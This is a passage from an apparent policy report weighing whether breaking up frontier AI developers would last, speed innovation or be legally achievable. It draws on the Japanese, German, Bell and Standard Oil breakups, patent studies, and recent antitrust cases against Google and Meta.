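Uekusa (1977), in *Effects of the Deconcentration Measures in Japan*, judges that the reforms significantly reduced concentration in individual markets and in the economy as a whole, at least during the 1950s. The authorities divided only 11 of 325 companies, but Uekusa also counts among the reforms the end of the zaibatsu, which made many companies independent, and the company splits under a separate law on post-war reorganization. He concludes that, in the longer run, government policy favoured larger companies again and gradually weakened the effect of the reforms.

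Early market shares partly support his view of the 1950s. Between 1937 and 1950, the share of the three largest producers fell from 83% to 57% in paper and from 68% to 39% in steel ships, according to Takeda. It barely changed in coal and rose from 40% to 56% in cement. War damage and the loss of Japan's empire must also have affected these figures.

In beer, the top three firms' share rose from 99.4% to 100%, even though the authorities had just divided the largest brewer. The two halves and their one big competitor still made up the whole market, so the top-three share could not show the division, but the concentration index would have fallen.

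### Groups without a family

The Americans had sold the zaibatsu shares to many small investors. Individuals owned 53% of Japanese shares in 1945, 69% in 1949 and 54% in 1953. Between 1945 and 1953, the combined share held by financial institutions and other companies fell from 36% to 16% and then returned to 36%, according to Takeda's figures.

Companies bought each other's shares largely to protect their managers. Companies with no controlling shareholder were easy to take over, and raiders bought stakes in them and made them pay to be left alone. *The History of Corporate Ownership in Japan* (Morck and Nakamura, 2003) explains that after the occupation ended in 1952, friendly companies began buying small stakes in one another to keep raiders out. The big banks soon organized these purchases. The resulting groups, called *keiretsu*, took shape in the 1950s and developed further in the 1960s.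 Many had old zaibatsu names, such as Mitsui.

Companies that hold small stakes in one another can together block almost any takeover of a member, even if no member controls another. Suppose that 20 companies each own 2% of every other company in the group. The other members then hold 19 × 2% = 38% of each company's shares. If they refuse to sell, a raider who wants a majority must buy just over 50 of the remaining 62 percentage points, or about four-fifths of the shares that outsiders own.

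The presidents of the main companies in each group also began to meet regularly. Mitsubishi's presidents, for example, met in a "Friday Club". These clubs had no legal authority over their members, but they let companies without a common parent coordinate their plans.

The banks could organize the new groups because the Americans had left them intact. Officials had considered at least five banks for division, including those of Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo. In July 1948 they announced that the end of the holding companies had made this unnecessary. The American antitrust staff in Tokyo strongly opposed the decision. A year later, Sebald warned that the families had exercised much of their control through banks and insurers that the programme had not touched.

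The keiretsu were looser than the zaibatsu, and no family ran them. They also linked companies from many industries, so they did not necessarily raise concentration in any one market. The Japanese breakup therefore looks more durable when measured by market shares than by the number of independent groups of people who ran the economy.

### Why some breakups lasted

The occupiers left both countries, so their departure alone cannot explain why some companies reunited and others did not. The German banks and IG Farben make the most useful comparison because they had the same occupiers and the same new government, and in both cases managers wanted to reunite. According to Huber, German politicians let only the banks merge because they expected large savings from national banks but not from a reunited chemical company. Huber's results suggest that the politicians were wrong to expect large savings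 from the banks. They also kept apart the successors of a steel combine, Vereinigte Stahlwerke, and a film producer, Universum Film.

How a company was divided probably also affected whether its successors merged again. Deutsche Bank's successors worked in different states, so their mergers took no choice away from borrowers. The regional Bell companies in America also served separate territories, and they merged quickly once the law allowed it. BASF and Bayer, however, made many of the same products, so a merger between them would have removed a competitor. Customers and competition authorities have more reason to resist such a merger.

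Successor companies need to be viable to stay separate, but viability alone is not enough. The state-level German banks worked well, and until 1952 their lending grew in parallel with that of other commercial banks, but they still reunited. The fragments of the Japanese trading companies were so small that they would probably have had to merge under almost any government.

Japan had the strongest permanent rule. Its 1947 antimonopoly law banned holding companies, and the ban lasted fifty years. The family pyramids did not return, but the law did not stop companies from linking up through many small stakes in one another. A similar ban in AI would have the same weakness, because it would not affect minority stakes such as those Amazon and Microsoft hold in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

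By the late 1940s, the United States also wanted Germany and Japan to be strong allies against the Soviet Union, which changed what it needed from their large companies. In *Antitrust in Japan*, Hadley (1970) describes how American planners turned from reform to recovery, while the Japanese government resisted the breakups but appeared to comply. A government that broke up its own AI companies would not leave as the Allies did, but it could lose the next election. Even if it stayed in power, competition with China could persuade it to let the successor companies merge again.

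## Whether breakups speed up innovation

A government competing with China would be much less willing to break up its AI companies if it expected their research to suffer. Economic theory gives reasons to expect either more research or less after a breakup. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has little reason to invent something that would replace a product it already sells at a good profit. Joseph Schumpeter had argued twenty years earlier that companies need such profits to pay for research and some protection from competitors to earn the money back.

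Most of the evidence on breakups comes from patents, which increased after Bell, Standard Oil and IG Farben were broken up. Competition authorities would consider that a success, but people who want more time to make advanced AI safe might see it as a drawback.

### Comparing patents

Patenting rises and falls for many reasons, so counting patents before and after a breakup gives only weak evidence of its effect. Economists therefore compare the change in patenting in technologies where the company was active with the change in similar technologies where it was not, much as Comanor and Scherer compared oil with steel.

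For example, the patent office divides the transmission of digital information into 25 groups. Between 1965 and 1974, Bell received at least five patents in each of seven groups, including data-switching networks, and three or fewer in each of the other 18, including cryptography. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared the seven groups with the 18, did the same in 74 other fields, and averaged the results.

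The two sets of technologies developed in parallel until 1981, which suggests that they would have continued to do so without the breakup. But any unrelated event that affected telecommunications in 1982 would look like an effect of the breakup.

### The Bell breakup

AT&T agreed to the breakup in January 1982. From then until 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicts (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all American patents, and the gap was not shrinking when the data ended.

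Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase. About 63% of it came from companies that already had patents, mostly in the same field, and 37% from companies or inventors with none. Many capable competitors seem to have been waiting for a chance to sell to the local telephone companies.

Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than expected, a fall of 24%. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the expected number from a weighted average of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), whose patenting had followed a similar path to Bell's. But the government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that encouraged IBM to do more research, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

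Bell and its successors kept producing major inventions. Each year, the successors filed about 16 more patents than expected among the most-cited 10% in their field, compared with a previous average of about 43. Work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 also led to four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. One of the Turing Awards went to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

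Bell also sometimes showed the reluctance Arrow described. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought customers who feared being recorded would make fewer calls.

The evidence that research became more varied is weaker. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 7% relative to the comparison group, but some of that rise is due to the 19% increase in patents, which would fill more categories even if inventors' interests hadn't changed. New patents also cited Bell's patents less often, but Bell was producing fewer patents to cite. The texts of new patents became about 5% less similar to earlier ones, though the confidence interval includes zero.

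Some of Bell's later decline falls outside the period Watzinger and Schnitzer studied. According to *American Affairs*, Lucent, the successor to Bell's equipment business, was almost three times as large as its next two rivals in 1999, but by 2008 it had shrunk to a fraction of that size and belonged to the French company Alcatel. It is hard to know whether the breakup contributed to this, because large companies in general moved away from science between 1980 and 2006, as Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018).

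### Free patents without a breakup

An earlier case against Bell helps separate the effect of ownership from the effect of access to technology. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which considered Bell vital to national security, lobbied against this. The 1956 settlement left Bell whole but required it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

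*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted how often other companies' new patents cited the patents Bell had to license. Citations rose by 17% in the first five years, and by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the antitrust suit had helped the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

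But innovation did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. After the 1984 breakup, the local companies could buy from outsiders, and patenting in telecommunications rose.

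The success outside telecommunications may not be due to the free patents alone. Newcomers in those industries also knew that the decree barred Bell from competing with them.

In AI, a court could similarly make a developer share its model weights. This would probably help other companies most in markets where the developer did not also control access to customers.

### Standard Oil

Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting in oil-related technologies grew by 14.9% relative to similar technologies after 1911, with a confidence interval from 5% to 25%. This is much weaker evidence than the Bell result. The early records mostly omit patent owners' names, so the researchers could not identify the technologies in which Standard Oil had been active. Instead, they counted a technology as oil-related if at least one patent from 1931 to 1940 had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name.

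This method could show an increase even if the breakup had no effect. A technology that grew quickly after 1911 would have more patents by the 1930s, so at least one of them would be more likely to mention oil. The spread of cars would also have encouraged research on oil, whoever owned the refineries.

### IG Farben

Bell's breakup was mainly vertical, but the Allies divided IG Farben into companies that did similar research. Poege measured how strongly the IG Farben breakup affected each of 135 chemical technologies. He used inventors' addresses to work out which successor would have owned each pre-war patent, then calculated the concentration index (of patents rather than sales) with IG Farben whole and divided. The table gives four examples from his data for 1925 to 1939.

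| Technology | IG Farben's share of patents | Index if whole | Index if divided | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyeing | 56% | 3,323 | 944 | 2,379 |
| Synthetic plastics | 51% | 2,647 | 869 | 1,778 |
| Pesticides | 31% | 1,078 | 380 | 698 |
| Drug development | 15% | 253 | 107 | 146 |

Technologies with larger falls gained more patents after 1952. Poege estimates that a fall of 200 points raised patenting by about 77%, or 36 patents a year, compared with a technology the breakup did not affect. He gave more weight to patents whose texts resembled later patents more than earlier ones, a sign of influence. The gap widened gradually and was still there in 1961, the last year he studied.

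The 77% figure probably exaggerates the effect because it compares the years after 1952 with 1948 to 1951, when patenting in the affected technologies was unusually low. Poege's coefficients imply an increase of about 44% over the pre-war years. For companies unconnected to IG Farben, they imply an increase of roughly 60% with either baseline. These percentages also depend on a formula that gives the first 200 points more weight than the next 1,800. A different measure, based only on how IG Farben's own research was spread among its successors, gives an increase of about 20% for a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation).

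As in the Bell case, outsiders accounted for most of the increase. German companies unconnected to IG Farben patented much more after the breakup, whereas foreign patenting had risen before it. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst also patented more than a comparison group of German electronics companies. The three kept working on the same broad technologies, but the texts of their patents became less alike.

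Outsiders may have patented more because IG Farben could no longer keep them out of its markets, or because they learned from its successors' new research. Poege examined 355 companies to compare these explanations. Patenting rose both among companies that had sold the same products as IG Farben and among those that had worked on the same technologies. When he considered both links together, the technological one was more robust. He concludes that knowledge spreading between companies was probably the main cause, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

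Post-war Germany was an unusual place for such a test. Poege accounted for bomb damage, dismantled factories and the loss of the Soviet zone, and still found the same result. Ederer (2021), in *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, praised an earlier draft but doubted that the breakup was as unrelated to competition policy as Poege assumed, because the Allies were also attacking cartels, many of them led by IG Farben. He added that the study does not show that breaking up dominant companies is good for innovation in general.

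### How far to trust the results

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation. Many patented inventions never reach a customer, and tougher competition can lead companies to patent ideas they otherwise wouldn't. Something like this happened in Germany, where the number of patents jumped in 1952 while their average quality fell for a few years. Research spending is a useful check in the Bell case. Telecommunications companies outside the Bell System raised it from about 4% of sales to about 6%, so they were doing more than filing extra patents.

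A harder problem is that there are only three breakups to study, and each industry was growing quickly for other reasons. Oil was growing because of the motor car, chemicals because of plastics, and telephones because of mobile phones and fibre optics. Watzinger and Schnitzer think it would be quite a coincidence if unrelated events had caused both the Bell and the Standard Oil increases. They also excluded software and data-processing patents, which new rules had encouraged around 1981, and still found an increase of 16%. Poege's result also holds without plastics. These checks make coincidence less likely, but the confidence intervals do not account for it.

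Other research suggests that weaker competition can help innovation. Kang (2025), in *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation*, studied all 461 known American cartels outside finance from 1975 to 2016. While companies were fixing prices, they filed 28% more patents and spent 16% more on research than similar companies in neighbouring markets. Patenting and research spending returned to their earlier levels when the cartels ended. The effect was strongest in fast-growing industries with many patents, and AI is growing fast.

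Kang's results do not necessarily contradict the breakup studies, because he measured only the cartel members' own innovation. Bell also patented less once it lost its protected position, while the field as a whole patented more. Cartels also don't form at random, and companies may be more willing to fix prices when they already have expensive research plans.

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses a mathematical model of the computer chip market to estimate the effect of competition. Without AMD as a competitor to Intel, it estimates, chips would have improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. One reason for the faster improvement is that chips last for years, so a monopolist has to improve them to persuade existing customers to buy again. That pressure is weaker for AI developers, which mostly charge for continued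 use of a model. Goettler also reports that competition speeds up innovation when a market grows quickly or buyers care much more about quality than price. Both conditions seem to fit the most advanced AI.

### Faster AI and time for safety

If a breakup did speed up AI research, businesses and consumers would probably get cheaper models and more kinds to choose from, but people working on safety would have less time. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress accelerated by the same 19% as telecommunications patents. An ability that was five years away would arrive about ten months sooner. The confidence interval of 7% to 31% gives a range of four to fourteen months.

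Safety research might accelerate too. If it sped up as much as other AI research, researchers would still know as much about safety by the time the dangerous ability arrived. But laws, international agreements and testing institutions take time to set up however fast research moves, so governments would still be less prepared. More varied research could also lead to designs that are easier to control, or to more ways of building something dangerous. The patent studies cannot show which is more likely.

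### Whether the mechanism applies to AI

In *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Schnitzer and Watzinger set two conditions for expecting a similar benefit today. The company must control something its competitors need and use it to shut them out, and those competitors must be ready to enter. AI easily meets the second condition, since many developers are only months behind the leaders. The first is doubtful because, although cloud companies control chips that other developers need, Anthropic became a leading developer while renting chips from its competitors.

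Separating a cloud company from its AI models would not create any new chips, whereas equipment makers could expand to serve their new customers after the Bell breakup. If chips are scarce, one AI developer can get more only if another gets fewer, so separation might change who does the research more than how much gets done. It could still help companies that build applications, because many applications need much less computing power.

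AI companies are also less able than Bell was to hold back inventions. A developer that delayed a better model to protect its current one would soon lose customers to a competitor. Google may be an exception, because AI answers can replace some of the searches that earn it advertising money, but competition already pushes it to offer those answers.

Dividing a frontier developer horizontally could slow its research, at least at first. IG Farben's large successors each started with working laboratories, but a leading AI model depends on one very large training run. Large single investments may be easier when competition is weak. Kang cites Macher and colleagues (2021), who found that cement producers were more likely to adopt a technology costing around $800 million when they faced less competition.

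According to Goldstein and Salib, better methods halve the cost of training to a given standard every eight months. By that figure, a successor with half the original company's computing power would reach that standard roughly eight months later than the undivided company, if it kept up with the new methods. The delay would be longer if the successors had to duplicate each other's experiments. Knowledge would also spread less easily than it did in German chemistry, where patents had to describe the inventions, because AI developers can keep their methods secret.

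The threat of further breakups could also slow research. Poege warns that companies may invest less if they expect the government to break them up whenever they succeed. West Germany avoided this by committing to no further breakups.

Someone who wants slower progress might therefore welcome the horizontal breakup of a leading developer. But the frontier would slow down only until the next company caught up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the frontier. If the United States divided all its leading developers and each fell eight months behind schedule, the open-weight models would overtake them after about four months, or somewhat later if the Americans had stronger models in reserve. Foreign companies also gained from the Bell breakup. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than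 it imported, but by 1988 it imported $2.6 billion more than it exported, according to a government report that Watzinger and Schnitzer cite.

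## What it takes to order and enforce a breakup

Any effect of a breakup on AI research would come years after a government decided to attempt one. In the United States, the government must prove that a company broke competition law and persuade a judge that a breakup is the right remedy. It then has to find a buyer or create a new company, supervise the result and keep the successors from merging. No American monopolization case against a large company has completed all these steps since the Bell breakup.

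### Proving a violation

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, requires the government to prove that a company has monopoly power in a particular market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out competitors. A company that grows large because it has a better product or better managers, or through luck, has done nothing illegal. The Supreme Court refused to break up United States Steel in 1920 partly because size alone is not an offence.

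The government's case against Google's search engine shows what such proof involves. Google received nearly 90% of American searches in 2020. It paid more than $26 billion a year to be the exclusive default search engine on browsers and phones, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Judge Amit Mehta found that these agreements closed about half of the market to competitors and kept them from collecting the user data they needed to improve. Google has appealed, disputing both the definition of the market and the claim that it harmed competition.

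A similar case against a frontier developer would be hard to win today. Prosecutors would probably define the market as consumer chatbots, which ChatGPT dominates. OpenAI would reply that the market also includes businesses that buy access to models, where its share is much smaller. Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to show that OpenAI had shut competitors out, because having the best-known chatbot is not enough.

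The Clayton Act, another American competition law, may offer an easier way to challenge shareholdings. It forbids a company from buying shares in another company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, and the government does not have to prove a monopoly. The government can also sue decades after the purchase. In 1949 it sued the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that du Pont had acquired around the end of the First World War. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the stake was illegal because it gave du Pont an advantage in selling paint and fabrics to General Motors.

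A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares as long as it gave up the right to vote them. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that du Pont had to give up the shares too. It finished doing so in 1965, sixteen years after the government sued.

Google and Amazon are in a somewhat similar position today, since both own shares in Anthropic and supply it. But their stakes are smaller than du Pont's, and Anthropic buys from several suppliers. The government would have to show that the shareholdings distort competition, and Anthropic might well rent the same chips from the same companies even if they owned no shares in it.

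### A breakup for safety would need a new law

American competition law gives judges no power to break up a company on the grounds that its products are dangerous. The Supreme Court considered a related question in 1978, in a case about an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and that judges may not reconsider that premise.

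Under this rule, the government could not obtain a breakup by showing that OpenAI's models might cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI could not defend an illegal monopoly by arguing that more competitors would cause more accidents. Safety might still affect which remedy a judge chose, because courts can consider the wider public interest when several remedies would restore competition.

Congress could pass a law that requires breakups for other reasons, as it did with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. That law required sprawling owners of gas and electricity companies to shrink into compact regional systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforced it company by company, and by the late 1950s the number of registered holding companies had fallen from more than 200 to fewer than 20.

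More recently, in April 2024, Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok, or face a ban. It did so for national security reasons rather than to protect competition. The Supreme Court upheld the law nine months later, a much faster process than any monopolization case. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times. A new statute could therefore spare the government years of proving a violation, but it would still need a president willing to enforce it.

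A safety statute would also need its own test for which companies to break up, because market share is a poor measure of danger. The law could use computing power or the results of capability tests instead, but Congress would have to update any fixed threshold often.

### Choosing the remedy

Once the government proves a violation, the judge chooses a remedy, usually after a second trial. American courts recognize four aims for a remedy: to free the market from the illegal conduct, end the monopoly, take away what the company gained illegally, and prevent it from monopolizing again.

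The Justice Department argues that a judge must first identify the remedies that would restore competition, and may weigh harm to other people only when choosing among them. It relies on the du Pont ruling of 1961, under which courts must also resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. If appeals courts agree, judges will find it harder to reject a strong remedy just because it is disruptive.

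Before ordering a breakup, judges also ask how much the company's position depended on its illegal conduct. Google already had 80% of American searches in 2009, and at least some of that lead came from having a good search engine. Nobody can know exactly what share it would have had without the illegal agreements. The Justice Department points out that courts have never required such exact proof, even for a breakup. But the weaker the link between the conduct and the company's position, the less willing a judge will be to break up the company. That link would probably be weak for an AI developer that owed most of its lead to research.

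The judge must also choose between a sale to another company and a spin-off, in which the parent's shareholders receive shares in a new company, as they did in the oil and telephone breakups. A sale ends the common ownership at once, but it needs a buyer who has enough money and whose purchase would not create a new competition problem. If Google had to sell DeepMind, many of the companies able to pay for it would already be large AI developers or cloud companies. A spin-off needs no buyer, but it leaves the two companies with the same shareholders for some time.

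Courts can appoint a trustee to carry out the sale if the company delays. In its advertising case against Google, the Department of Justice (2025) asked for a trustee to oversee the sales and a monitor to check that Google obeyed the rest of the order.

### Supervising the Bell System

The Bell case took more than nine years from lawsuit to breakup. The government sued in November 1974, and the trial did not begin until 1981. AT&T settled in January 1982, filed a detailed plan of reorganization that December, and gave up its local networks on 1 January 1984, two years after agreeing to the breakup. OpenAI released its first GPT model less than nine years before the end of 2026.

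Judge Harold Greene, who had presided over the trial, then supervised the decree until 1996. The decree barred the seven regional companies from long-distance service, from manufacturing equipment and from selling information services, because they might use their local monopolies to hurt competitors in those markets. A regional company that wanted an exception had to convince the Justice Department and then the judge that it could not use its monopoly this way.

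The companies made about 35 to 40 such requests a year. As requests piled up, decisions slowed, and by 1993 the average request was close to four years old. At that pace, an AI company that asked for permission for a product in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have got its answer in late 2026, when it would probably no longer have wanted to pursue the product.

The court still had to supervise the Bell companies after the breakup, which partly contradicts supporters' hope that separating two businesses will spare courts that work. Much of the supervision came from the limits on lines of business, which stopped the regional companies from recreating the combination the court had just broken up. A decree without such limits would be easier to supervise, but a cloud company separated from its AI models could then train new ones.

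The same problem would affect Ramzanali's draft bill, which would let cloud companies use AI models to run the cloud but not to sell AI services. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether an automated assistant that repairs customers' software is part of running the cloud or an AI service. AI companies launch new products constantly, so these disputes would probably arise more often than they did with Bell.

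### Powers in Europe and Britain

The European Commission can order a breakup without first winning in court, although the company can appeal. For an ordinary abuse of market power, conduct remedies take priority under EU law unless they would work less well or burden the company more. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission can also impose a breakup or temporarily ban a company from buying others if it finds that the company's platform has broken the law's rules at least three times in eight years. The Commission has never used either power to break up a large technology company.

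The European Commission may yet order a breakup of Google. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for much the same conduct in online advertising that the American government had challenged. Google offered changes to its conduct that November and went to court in January 2026 to overturn the decision. The EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, has signalled that a structural remedy appears necessary, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026).

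Britain comes closest to allowing a breakup without an offence. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market and order a company to sell assets if the market works badly, even if the company has obeyed the law. In 2009 the CMA's predecessor told the airport company BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two largest Scottish airports. BAA challenged the order in court and sold Stansted, the last of the three, in 2013.

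So even this much simpler process took four years from order to final sale, and airports are far easier to separate than AI laboratories. In July 2025, the CMA finished an investigation of cloud computing. It found problems with competition but did not order a breakup, and recommended considering special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Like American law, the British test concerns competition, so the CMA could not use it to break up a company just because its AI was unsafe.

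### How American courts treat breakups now

In the past three decades, the US government has asked courts to break up three large technology companies, one of them twice, but it has not yet succeeded.

| Case | Government sued | Breakup sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1998 | Separate Windows from other software | A judge ordered it in 2000; an appeals court reversed the order in 2001 |
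| Google search | 2020 | Sell the Chrome browser | The judge refused in 2025; both sides have appealed |
| Meta | 2020 | Sell Instagram and WhatsApp | The government lost in 2025 and has appealed |
| Google advertising | 2023 | Sell the AdX exchange, and perhaps later the rest of the ad server | The judge refused in 2026; Google has appealed |

The Microsoft case came closest. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered the company to split into one business for Windows and another for its remaining software. A year later the appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it cancelled the breakup because Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy, had not adequately explained how a breakup would restore competition, and had relied partly on violations that the appeals court rejected. The court also removed him from the case for talking to reporters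 about the case.

The appeals court told the next judge to look more closely at the link between Microsoft's conduct and its monopoly. It also noted that courts had usually divided companies formed by mergers. If Microsoft was one integrated company, each successor might have to rebuild departments that the other had kept. OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that they are integrated companies. The Justice Department gave up on a breakup in September 2001 and settled for conduct rules, which lasted until 2011.

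The Meta case shows how a market can change while a lawsuit is under way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, mainly because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends, but Meta says that friends' posts are now less than 15% of Facebook's main feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case.

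A case against an AI developer could easily fail for the same reason. The lead among business customers has already changed hands within about three years, and all of the four cases except Microsoft's took longer than that to reach a decision on remedies. A different company might be leading by the time a court ruled.

### Google's search engine

Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he refused to make it sell Chrome. He thought the government had asked for too much, because Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose the illegal agreements. He also expected a sale to be messy and risky.

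The judge's order bans exclusive agreements and makes Google share some search data and results with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. The ban also covers Google's AI products. AI chatbots were hardly part of the 2023 liability trial, but by the 2025 remedies hearing the judge regarded them as a potential threat to Google's dominance.

Google may still pay to be the default search engine, as long as the agreements are not exclusive. Mehta feared that a ban on payments would hurt the phone and browser companies that receive them. He acknowledged that allowing the payments could make his remedies less effective and wrote that he hoped Google would not outbid its competitors.

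The government and a group of states filed notices of appeal in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). But in its October brief, the Justice Department asked only for a ban on the payments and did not try to revive the sale of Chrome. It argued for quick action because new AI products could challenge Google now, and Google might use its monopoly profits to stop them. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

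The search order has also been hard to put into practice. After the September 2025 ruling, the two sides could not agree on how to word it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) did not settle their differences until December, in a 95-page opinion. The two sides were still fighting over the order in October 2026. Google complained that enforcers wanted measures beyond what the court had imagined, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

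### Google's advertising business

The advertising case is the most useful guide to how a court might treat a request to break up an AI company. The main question was whether to separate two linked services within one technology company, and the judge considered AI in her decision.

When someone opens a web page, the publisher's *ad server* decides which advertisement to show. An *ad exchange* auctions the space to advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together. Google had 91% of the market for publishers' ad servers.

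Google had also rigged the auctions in its own favour. "First look" let AdX buy advertising space before other exchanges could bid, and "last look" let it see the best competing bid before making its own. Supporters of vertical separation see the same kind of danger in AI.

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX within twelve months. Google would also have had to publish the software that picks the winning advertisement in DFP, so that a neutral organization could run it. If competition had not returned after three years, Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP. The government also asked for rules on Google's conduct. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) gives their duration as fifteen years, while PPC Land gives ten.

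On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected the sales and ordered six years of conduct rules, the period Google had proposed. The main rules are these:

- AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers.
- Both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, a free auction system that many publishers already use.
- Google may not bring back first look or last look.
- Publishers may set different minimum prices for different bidders.
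- Google's main tool for advertisers may not favour AdX when it bids.

A monitor and a technical committee will check that Google complies. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief" and noted that Google had offered more concessions during and after the trial. Montoya, who criticizes the ruling, agrees that these rules are a good first step. But she points out that Brinkema rejected almost all the rules against retaliation and left out DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers. She also thinks setting up the enforcement system will take time, leaving perhaps five years for Google to lose its monopoly.

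#### Why the judge refused

According to Montoya, Brinkema thought that a breakup would be too complex and too much work for Google, and that rules on data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same thing. Google estimates that AdX handles 55 million requests per second, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), and publishers depend on it for income. PPC Land adds that small publishers use DFP for free and that an interruption could hurt them.

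She also criticized the government for asking for a sale without a committed buyer. Some companies had testified that they were interested but could not commit before examining the business. Few companies would promise to buy a business before knowing its price and what it includes, so this standard is hard to meet. Microsoft was one of the few obvious candidates, but its purchase would have needed its own antitrust review.

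Another of Brinkema's reasons was that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of the kind of advertising at issue, although she accepted that it had affected advertising less than search. She worried more generally that a breakup could take three to five years, by which time the market might look very different. Appeals would delay it further, whereas conduct rules could start within a year.

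The government had warned that Google would find new ways to favour itself. Montoya writes that the government had evidence of Google replacing one unfair practice with another and breaking orders in other countries. Brinkema gave this little weight. In her view, courts do not impose breakups to make certain that a company has no reason to break the law again. She also agreed with Google that courts do not use breakups to remedy illegal tying.

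This reasoning would make vertical separation in AI very difficult under existing law. Supporters of separation want to remove the motive for unfair treatment, but Brinkema did not consider that a sufficient reason for a breakup even after Google had treated competitors unfairly for years. An AI developer would also be more complex than an ad exchange and might have fewer possible buyers, and its market changes faster. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling, though, and an appeals court could still reject her approach.

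Google had appealed by late October, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The Justice Department said in September that it was still considering its options. The government also has upcoming monopolization trials against Amazon and Apple, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### Whether the government made a good case

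Some supporters of breakups blame the judges. Barry Lynn, who directs the Open Markets Institute, called their rulings acts of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic and used to enforce competition and consumer law for a state, puts more of the blame on the government. In an interview with both men, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Kshirsagar says enforcers concentrated on proving the violation and did not recruit enough engineers to plan the remedy. When Google said separating its systems was nearly impossible, the government had no convincing answer.

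Kshirsagar also finds Google's position inconsistent. Google advertises its AI as excellent at rewriting software, he says, so it should be able to use that AI to separate its advertising systems. Lynn largely agrees that the Justice Department explained the remedy badly. He thinks the change of administration in 2025 made this worse, because a new team took over a case others had prepared.

The criticism seems fair, but better engineering evidence would have answered only some of Brinkema's objections. Besides writing new code, Google would have to test it and move publishers to the new system without interrupting millions of auctions per second. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports trial testimony that opening up DFP's auction software would take about two years, twice as long as the government had proposed. Better engineering evidence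 also would not have produced a committed buyer or changed the judge's view of tying cases.

The government would need this expertise even more in an AI case. Most people who know how a frontier developer's systems fit together work for that developer or a competitor. Unless the government hired some of them before filing the lawsuit, the judge would hear mainly from the company's own engineers about whether the company could be split up.

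### The demand that Google sell its AI shareholdings

The government has tried once to use a competition case to change who owns AI developers. In November 2024, as part of the search case, the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, including Anthropic. The Department feared that Google could use such investments to influence or weaken them.

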